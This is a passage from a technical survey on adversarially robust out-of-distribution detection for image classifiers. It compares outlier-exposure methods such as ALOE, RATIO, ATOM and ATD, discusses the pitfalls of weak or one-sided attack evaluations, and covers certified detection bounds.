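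In mid-2020, a few months after the ALOE and RATIO papers appeared, the collection's creators withdrew it because it contained derogatory labels and offensive images. They asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Later work has used smaller collections instead, including Tiny ImageNet, other reduced versions of ImageNet, and Food-101, a set of food photographs. A recent result for "ALOE" may therefore be hard to compare with the originally published figures, because the network may have been trained on different outliers.

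Replacing 80 Million Tiny Images can also improve detection. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), the team behind ALOE, tried this with their method *ATOM* in an experiment on CIFAR-100. When they used a version of ImageNet instead, the share of unattacked outliers that the detector accepted fell from 32.30% to 15.49%. They found far fewer near-duplicates of CIFAR images in the ImageNet version.

### Outliers that are too easy

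Using outliers that look nothing like the inliers helps avoid known classes, but it can also make detection worse. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ALOE and on ATD, which trains a separate detector, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers. When house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise replaced Tiny ImageNet and nothing else changed, detection became markedly worse for both methods, particularly under attack. The paper describes Tiny ImageNet as ALOE's own outlier set, although the original ALOE used 80 Million Tiny Images.

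A related experiment shows how large the effect can be. Mirzaei and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier with an added "outlier" class. They took each class of a dataset in turn as the inliers, used the other classes as test outliers, and averaged the results. The attack perturbed inliers and outliers with 1,000 PGD steps, within 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for larger ones. Each table cell gives the AUROC in percent, first without an attack and then with both inliers and outliers attacked.

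| Inliers | Random noise as outliers | ImageNet as outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 → 15.2 | 87.3 → 69.3 | 87.4 → 70.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 → 11.9 | 79.6 → 64.5 | 79.6 → 61.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 60.1 → 11.6 | 90.0 → 42.8 | 99.4 → 94.6 |
| Covid-19 images | 40.7 → 0.0 | 62.7 → 23.4 | 79.6 → 58.3 |
| Head CT scans | 59.0 → 0.5 | 61.8 → 1.3 | 87.3 → 68.6 |

RODEO generates its outliers by using an image generator to turn each inlier into a similar outlier, such as a damaged version of the same object. For CIFAR, these work little or no better than ordinary ImageNet photographs. For medical scans, photographs offer almost no protection, and outliers derived from the scans are much better. The best choice therefore depends on the inliers, and results for CIFAR are weak evidence about which outliers would suit a hospital system.

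Mirzaei and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model, in which the inliers, the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers each follow a normal distribution. The best classifier places its boundary halfway between the inliers and the auxiliary outliers, so auxiliary outliers that are further away move the boundary outwards. Suppose that the inliers have a mean of 0, the test outliers have a mean of 4, both have a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any point by 0.5:

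| Mean of the auxiliary outliers | Boundary | Attacked inliers rejected | Attacked outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69.1% |

This would explain missed anomalies at a fixed threshold, but not the experiments' drop in AUROC. Distant outliers move the boundary without changing the order of the points, so the AUROC under attack is 98.3% in all three rows. A defender could undo the damage by using inliers to set the threshold.

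Their model of diversity explains this better. If all auxiliary outliers lie on one side of the inliers, the detector learns to detect outliers only on that side and misses test outliers on the opposite side. If they surround the inliers, the detector learns a closed boundary that catches outliers from every direction. Random noise and digits differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in a few obvious ways, and a network can learn to detect those differences without learning to distinguish a dog from a wolf.

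RATIO's house-number classifier shows that training on outliers far from the inliers isn't harmful in itself. Its auxiliary photographs are easy to tell apart from house numbers, yet its AUROC was 97.5% when Augustin and colleagues attacked the test outliers. These included other photographs, so they had much in common with the auxiliary ones. In the RODEO experiment, by contrast, the auxiliary digits resembled neither the inliers nor the test outliers.

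A CIFAR-10 network trained with varied photographs as outliers can also reject house numbers, but one trained with house numbers does badly on photographs, so the benefit seems to transfer mainly in one direction.

### Selecting the outliers during training

Even a varied collection may contain mostly easy images. ATOM ("Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining") therefore chooses its outliers again before every epoch, according to what the network still finds difficult. The classifier has an extra class for outliers, and the probability of this class is the outlier score. One epoch goes as follows:

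1. Draw 400,000 candidates at random from the auxiliary collection.
2. Compute the current network's outlier score for each candidate, without perturbing it.
3. Sort the candidates from the lowest score, which means most like an inlier, to the highest.
4. Skip a fraction $q$ of the list from the low end and keep the next 100,000.
5. Train for one epoch on the inliers and the selected outliers, using PGD to perturb half of the outliers in each batch.

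Selecting outliers adds little computation, because scoring the candidates needs no gradients. Chen and colleagues used held-out images from the auxiliary collection to choose $q$ = 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The table shows how selection and perturbation each affect FPR95, here the percentage of outliers accepted. The attack perturbs only the outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, outliers attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, outliers attacked |
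|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random outliers, perturbed | 2.65 | 44.31 | 51.50 | 70.33 |
| Selected outliers, unperturbed | 1.87 | 99.90 | 36.94 | 99.97 |
| Selected outliers, perturbed (ATOM) | 1.69 | 20.55 | 32.30 | 38.72 |

Selecting which outliers to train on roughly halves the number of anomalies missed under attack if training also perturbs those outliers, but gives no protection otherwise.

Selection alone helps against ordinary image damage such as blur. For each test outlier, Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted copies and kept the one the detector scored as most like an inlier. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on random perturbed outliers accepted 42.28% of these images as inliers, compared with 30.58% for the one trained on selected but unperturbed outliers and 25.26% for ATOM. On CIFAR-100, ATOM still accepted 93.15%.

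Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to informative outliers close to the decision boundary. Their own results for different values of $q$ suggest another explanation for the CIFAR datasets. The figures are again FPR95 with the outliers attacked:

| Candidates skipped | House numbers as inliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.02 | 36.80 | 68.32 |
| Hardest 12.5% | 39.61 | 20.55 | 34.66 |
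| Hardest 25% | 52.39 | 24.93 | 40.37 |
| Hardest 50% | 59.72 | 22.39 | 38.72 |
| Hardest 75% | 66.20 | 21.87 | 62.66 |

When the inliers are house numbers, training on the hardest outliers works best by far. The auxiliary photographs contain few house numbers, so a hard image among them is almost always a real outlier.

On CIFAR-10, training on the hardest candidates gives the worst result. Once training excludes them, the choice among the rest barely matters under attack. Even the easiest quarter gives an FPR95 of 21.87% under attack, compared with 44.31% for a random selection. The main benefit under attack therefore seems to come from avoiding images that show known classes, rather than from finding informative ones. Harder outliers do help on unattacked images, where FPR95 is 1.69% with ATOM's usual setting and 5.35% with the easiest quarter.

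Mining can magnify the problem of known classes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one candidate in 20 looks exactly like a typical inlier. With random selection and ATOM's λ of 1, the best outlier score for a typical inlier is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. If training instead uses the hardest quarter of candidates, all of these images are selected and make up a fifth of that quarter. The best score for a typical inlier then rises to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, and the threshold has to move accordingly.

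ATOM perturbs only the outliers in training, so it is half of a joint method. Its published tests don't attack the inliers either. When Mirzaei and colleagues attacked both inliers and outliers within 8/255, ATOM's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.8% to 5.1%. Training on perturbed inliers helped ALOE somewhat, but its AUROC still fell from 84.3% to 27.8%, far below chance. A developer could add ATOM's outlier selection to ALOE or RATIO, replacing only their random draw of outliers.

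Botschen and colleagues (2025) make outliers harder in a different way, by perturbing synthetic outliers to lower their energy. The energy of an image is $-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$. Detectors that use energy as a score treat low energy as a sign of an inlier, so lowering an outlier's energy attacks this score. RATIO's attack instead makes predictions on outliers less uniform. The two attacks aren't interchangeable, because adding the same positive number to every logit lowers the energy but leaves all class probabilities unchanged. A network can therefore give a uniform prediction to an outlier and still assign it a low energy, which the outlier loss of ALOE and RATIO doesn't penalise.

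### Can a detector do without auxiliary outliers?

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* argues that large outlier collections are impractical and proposes SaGD, which trains only on perturbed inliers. SaGD maps images into two curved spaces where images of the same class lie close together. It also looks for network weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, because adversarial training tends to produce weights without this stability. SaGD classifies an image as an outlier if it is far from its $k$th nearest training inlier.

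SaGD clearly outperforms two methods that use outliers, both trained here with Food-101. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over six sets of test outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 88.22 | 72.56 | 79.31 | 78.48 |
| ATD | 94.15 | 79.63 | 82.90 | 66.18 |
| SaGD | 95.77 | 94.70 | 87.26 | 88.13 |

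However, the attacks were probably too weak to establish robustness. On CIFAR-100, SaGD detected outliers slightly better under PGD than without an attack, which shouldn't happen if the attack targets the detector. The test description lists five standard attacks on classifiers, each with ten steps at 8/255, but none that targets SaGD's nearest-neighbour distance. ATOM also had an AUROC of 72.56% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but only 5.1% in tests by Mirzaei and colleagues at the same radius, although the two sets of tests used different training and test outliers.

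These attacks did harm some networks. Leaving the inliers unperturbed in SaGD's training raised its FPR95 under PGD from 28.69% to 73.22% on CIFAR-10. This result confirms the finding from ALOE's ablation that adversarial training on inliers can protect a detector to some extent.

The comparison is also limited evidence against joint training because it leaves out ALOE and RATIO, and the two methods it does include were trained on photographs of food, a narrow choice of outliers. SaGD shows that a well-designed representation can compete with training on badly chosen outliers. We don't yet know whether it can compete with training on varied outliers when an attack targets SaGD's own score.

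### What outliers may cost on unusual inliers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training on outliers doesn't fix a more basic problem, which is that a classifier's confidence measures which known class an image belongs to rather than whether it belongs to any of them.

Part of their argument is about how well one set of outliers can represent another. They took the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet and kept only the directions that best separated the inliers from one particular set of outliers. Detection improved on that set but got worse on others, such as textures.

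In a smaller experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra outlier class. It then recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble a porcupine more than they resemble a cup. The result is relevant to ATOM and RODEO, which also use an extra class. But two kinds of object are a very small sample of possible outliers, and the experiment mainly confirms that training outliers need to be varied.

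Li and colleagues' most serious finding is that outlier exposure can reduce accuracy on shifted inliers, which are images that show known classes in an unfamiliar form. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained with unperturbed outlier exposure, and found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10%. They attribute the drop to the uniform target, which teaches the network to be unsure about a wide range of images, including some that it could otherwise have classified. For example, a dog in fog or in a drawing may look more like an auxiliary outlier than like a CIFAR-10 dog.

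They also report lower accuracy on ordinary inliers, but in the earlier ALOE and RATIO experiments, outlier exposure left clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly higher than ordinary training did. The drop may depend on the choice of outliers or the training recipe, so it is too early to assume a 10% loss for every version of outlier exposure.

Li and colleagues didn't test joint training, but its outlier term uses the same uniform target. Perturbing the outliers extends that target to a region around each outlier, which could do more damage to shifted inliers. The inlier term counteracts this by keeping predictions stable, but only for changes within ε_in. Fog or a change of artistic style can alter thousands of colour values by far more than 8/255, so neither ALOE nor RATIO trains directly against shifts of that size.

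## What stronger and two-sided attacks show

When an attack perturbed both inliers and outliers on CIFAR-10, ALOE's AUROC was 91.26% in the original tests but 35.9% in the tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. The later tests used eight times the radius, a longer attack and different auxiliary outliers, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

### Why published scores aren't comparable

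The main tests differ in which images they attack, how far they may change them and how long they search:

| Test | Images attacked | Radius | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (ALOE) | Both at once | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | 10 |
| Augustin and colleagues (RATIO) | Outliers only | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 100 |
| *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* | Each alone, then both | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 10, or 100 for its own method |
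| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Each alone, then both | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 40 |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | Both at once | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 1,000 |

RATIO tests thoroughly for missed anomalies, with five restarts from random points. But it doesn't attack the inliers, so its "worst-case AUROC" doesn't measure the false alarms such attacks could cause.

Suppose a detector accepts scores above 0.55, and gives two inliers scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and two outliers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose also that an attacker can move any score by 0.3.

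| Attack | Inlier scores | Outlier scores | AUROC | False alarms | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.2 | 100% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Outliers raised | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.5 | 75% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Inliers lowered | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 75% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Both | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.5 | 25% | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The two inliers and two outliers form four pairs, and each one-sided attack reverses one of them. Applying both attacks at once reverses three, because the gap in each pair shrinks by 0.6 instead of 0.3.

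The error rates at a fixed threshold don't compound like this, because attacking the outliers doesn't change the false alarms and attacking the inliers doesn't change the missed anomalies. This supports the view in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that one-sided AUROC is the more reasonable measure in practice. Two-sided AUROC is still useful for a system that may face either attack, which needs one threshold that works against both. In the example, the best threshold has an average error rate of 25% when the attacker perturbs only the outliers and 50% when the attacker perturbs both.

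### What a sound test needs

A test has to attack the score that the detector uses. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* shows this with OSAD (open-set adversarial defence), which adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained classifier and uses no auxiliary outliers. Its inventors had tested it only with attacks on the label. On CIFAR-10, such an attack on the inliers reduced classification accuracy to 41.9% but left an AUROC of 81.3%. An attack on the detection score reduced the AUROC to 54.4% but left an accuracy of 77.7%.

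The attack also has to push scores in both directions. Stoica and colleagues tested PRO, a detector that perturbs each image to lower its score before classifying it as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, one version had an AUROC of 38.82% under an attack that minimised the score and 28.38% under an attack that maximised it. Reporting only the first attack would have made the detector look about 10 points more robust.

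Even a well-aimed attack can miss the most harmful perturbation, so the AUROC measured under attack is only an upper bound on the true worst-case AUROC. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, place the true value between two limits:

$$\text{guaranteed AUROC} \;\le\; \text{worst-case AUROC} \;\le\; \text{AUROC under a known attack}$$

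The lower limit requires a mathematical proof. More steps and restarts can only bring the upper limit closer to the truth.

Several checks can expose a weak attack. One is to add steps until the AUROC stops falling. Another is to try perturbations made for other networks or found without gradients. If these lower the AUROC more than PGD on the network itself does, the network's gradients probably don't lead PGD to the strongest perturbations. A third check is to increase the radius, which should lower the AUROC further.

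Finally, researchers should report the threshold they used and how they chose it. For FPR95 under attack, Chen and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the perturbed inliers. A deployed detector needs a threshold chosen in advance, usually on unperturbed images. That threshold would be higher, so ALOE would miss fewer than the reported 53.99% of perturbed outliers on CIFAR-10, but it would reject more than 5% of perturbed inliers. Reporting both error rates at a threshold fixed before the attack would show how often a user would encounter each error.

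### The 2022 re-test

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (NeurIPS 2022) is the main historical re-test. It trained and tested all the defences at 8/255, so ALOE wasn't disadvantaged by the small radius it originally used. The auxiliary outliers were food photographs from Food-101, and the test outliers came from eight datasets, which included images of digits, birds, flowers and scenes.

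The table shows AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the inliers. HAT is the helper-based adversarial training that HALO later built on. The first four methods use confidence as their score, while ATD uses its own score.

| Training | Auxiliary outliers | No attack | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
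| HAT | None | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| AOE | Unperturbed | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| ALOE | Perturbed | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATD | Perturbed | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

ALOE stays above chance when only the in-distribution or only the out-of-distribution images are attacked, but falls far below chance when both are. It still beats ordinary adversarial training by 11 points under this two-sided attack, so the auxiliary outliers help. AOE already achieves almost all of this gain, and perturbing the outliers during training adds only 0.2 points, compared with 13 points at 1/255. HAT does better than ALOE under the same attack without using any outliers, so a better inlier loss can matter more than an outlier loss.

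On CIFAR-100, ALOE, which perturbs the outliers during training, did slightly worse than AOE under the two-sided attack (12.7% versus 15.7%). Replacing confidence with a Mahalanobis score raised ALOE to 26.4%, still well below chance.

The researchers also tested the networks at half the radius, with these results:

| Training, confidence score | Inliers attacked at 4/255 | Outliers attacked at 4/255 | Both attacked at 4/255 |
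|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.3 | 56.4 | 39.4 |
| HAT | 66.5 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| AOE | 65.8 | 65.4 | 51.4 |
| ALOE | 66.7 | 61.2 | 37.3 |

ALOE's 37.3% is about half of the 75.52% that Chen and colleagues measured at the same radius. Both tests used ten steps of 1/255, so a longer attack can't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues trained their network at 4/255 with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, while the re-tested network was trained at 8/255 with food photographs. The test outliers also differed. The re-test therefore shows that ALOE's recipe doesn't transfer reliably to a new training radius and different outliers, but not that a stronger attack breaks the original network.

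ALOE's result under inlier attacks also looks too good. Doubling the radius lowered its AUROC by 0.3 points, from 66.7% to 66.4%, while AOE and HAT each lost more than 10 points. The ten-step attack on ALOE's inliers may have stalled. The researchers checked longer attacks on HAT, OSAD and ATD, but not on ALOE. Results for HAT and OSAD were stable after ten steps, while ATD's took about 50.

### How much of ATD's lead comes from its design?

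The researchers blame the failure of earlier defences on two problems. Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate, which tends to harm detection. They also argue that training on auxiliary outliers works only if these closely resemble the outliers that appear in use, and they usually don't.

ATD ("Adversarially Trained Discriminator") is designed to solve both. It trains a small separate network to distinguish inliers from outliers using internal features of a classifier trained with HAT. The training outliers include real auxiliary images and artificial features from a generator trained to fool the detector. Training perturbs only the real images.

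The stronger AutoAttack lowered ATD's two-sided AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 69.3% to 68.8%. Perturbations made for seven other detectors did less damage than attacking ATD directly, leaving its AUROC at 86.5% or higher, so there was no sign of misleading gradients.

The comparison with ALOE was less fair than it looked, though. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that ATD's feature extractor had been trained on extra images, labelled by another classifier, that the other methods didn't have. When they tested ATD without this data and with different auxiliary outliers, its two-sided AUROC was 48.9%, and it led ALOE by 13 points instead of 41. On the five outlier sets other than handwritten digits, it led by only about 5 points.

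The extra data can't explain ATD's whole lead in the 2022 tests, because a version that worked directly on images, without the pretrained extractor, still reached 56.0%. A separate detector may have an easier task than a classifier whose confidence must be used for both labelling and detection.

### Newer tests of the same objective

The most informative recent scores for ALOE come from Lyons Keenan and colleagues (2025), who retrained every network at the test radius. TRADES, which trains on inliers alone, is a useful comparison. The AUROCs below are percentages averaged over outlier sets, except for the traffic-sign test, which has only one set.

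| Inliers | Radius | ALOE, no attack | TRADES, no attack | ALOE, both attacked | TRADES, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 68.4 | 66.3 | 27.9 | 32.4 |
| Traffic signs | 8/255 | 91.5 | 93.8 | 53.9 | 59.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2/255 | 56.2 | 64.7 | 32.2 | 28.8 |

TRADES wins under the two-sided attack on three of the four inlier sets. On CIFAR-10, it beats ALOE on every set of test outliers except handwritten digits. These results don't prove that training on perturbed outliers is harmful, because the two methods also use different losses on inliers. ALOE builds on ordinary adversarial training, which was much weaker than HAT in the 2022 tests.

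Tiny ImageNet is the exception, but ALOE's 32.2% there is still below chance, even though the radius was a quarter of the one used for CIFAR. In the 2022 tests, which used a radius of 4/255, ALOE's two-sided AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 0.5%, compared with 12.7% for ordinary adversarial training.

Mirzaei and colleagues used the longest attack and restarted it from ten random points. Their two-sided AUROC of 27.8% for ALOE on CIFAR-10 is close to the 28.7% from 2022, but this probably isn't independent confirmation. The two papers share three authors and report identical AUROCs without an attack, 84.3% for ALOE and 94.3% for ATD, which suggests that they tested the same networks. If so, the ALOE network had been trained at the test radius, and a hundred times as many steps lowered its AUROC by less than one point and ATD's by 0.2 points.

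A summary table in the same paper instead lists ALOE at 97.8% without an attack and 5.0% with one. These figures almost certainly belong to ATOM, which scored 98.3% and 6.7% in the 2022 tests. The table appears to have the two methods' CIFAR-10 results swapped.

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested harder outliers by randomly choosing 60% of a dataset's classes as inliers and using the rest as test outliers, repeating this with five splits. On CIFAR-10, ALOE's AUROC was 52.4% without an attack, barely better than guessing, and 25.6% with one. Ordinary adversarial training had 65.2% and 20.6%. ALOE probably did so poorly on unattacked images because the held-out CIFAR-10 classes look so much like the inlier classes.

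None of these re-tests includes RATIO. Lyons Keenan and colleagues left it out because they studied $\ell_\infty$ attacks. We can't infer from ALOE's scores how RATIO, with its larger outlier radius, would perform when an attacker also perturbs inliers, because the tested ALOE networks had equal radii for inliers and outliers.

ROSS, a different approach from Stoica and colleagues (2026), is added to an existing detector and relies on how stable the detector's score is under small changes. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, one version had an AUROC of 57.13% when the attack minimised the score and 58.48% when it maximised it. Both results are only modestly above chance, but they show that some robustness is possible without retraining the classifier on perturbed outliers.

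### What certified detection proves

For outliers, a certificate is a proven upper limit on the model's confidence anywhere within the perturbation radius. GOOD, the certified method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, obtains one with interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each unit's value under any allowed perturbation. These intervals tend to become too wide in large networks, and training to keep them narrow reduces accuracy.

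ProoD, a later method, avoids some of this cost by certifying only a small separate detector. Franco and colleagues use the same construction in their method, DISTRO. The detector estimates the probability $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ that an image is an inlier, and the final prediction mixes the classifier's output with the uniform distribution:

$$p_k(x) = P(k\mid x,\text{in})\,P(\text{in}\mid x) + \tfrac{1}{K}\big(1-P(\text{in}\mid x)\big)$$

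The classifier's own probability can't exceed 1, so the confidence is at most $\tfrac{1}{K}+\tfrac{K-1}{K}P(\text{in}\mid x)$. For example, if the proof shows that no allowed perturbation of an outlier can raise $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ above 0.2, the confidence over ten classes can't exceed 28%, whatever the classifier outputs.

Franco and colleagues also prove a limit for ordinary classifiers using randomized smoothing. It replaces a network's prediction with its average prediction over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging smooths out sudden jumps, so a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $r$ can change any class's average probability by at most

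$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{r}{\sigma}\;\approx\;0.8\,\frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, the limit is 0.40, so an average confidence of 10% on an outlier can't rise above 50%. Keeping the same limit at RATIO's outlier radius of 1.0 would require $\sigma = 2.0$, twice the range of colour values, and a network could recognise very little in such noisy images.

The theorem as printed covers only images with a smoothed confidence above 50%, and it uses a radius that grows with that confidence. When the confidence is above about 66%, the theorem's upper limit exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. However, the proof doesn't need the 50% minimum, and the limit is most useful for outliers with low confidence.

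For inliers, DISTRO certifies the label but not the confidence, so a perturbed stop sign could provably keep its label while its confidence falls below the detector's threshold. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a smoothed classifier that abstains when it is too uncertain. The paper derives two radii. Within the first, the label stays the same and the uncertainty stays low, which rules out a false alarm. Within the second, the classifier either keeps its label or abstains, which rules out a confident mistake but not a false alarm.

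DISTRO's guarantee thus covers only missed anomalies, and Däubener and colleagues' covers only false alarms. The smoothing limit could in principle cover both, because it restricts decreases in probability as well as increases. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.25, if an inlier's true class has an average probability of 95%, an attack can't lower it below 55%. A threshold between 50% and 55% would then provably separate this inlier from the outlier in the example above, even if an attacker perturbed both.

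Such a certificate would apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Estimating the average takes many noisy copies of each image, so the guarantee holds only with high probability and every prediction takes more computation. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* reported in 2022 that certified methods were still weaker than adversarial training at 8/255. Augustin and colleagues had found much the same for classification in 2020. A two-sided certificate would be useful only if a wide gap remained between enough real inliers and outliers after the noise was added. Joint training on noisy images might help create that gap.
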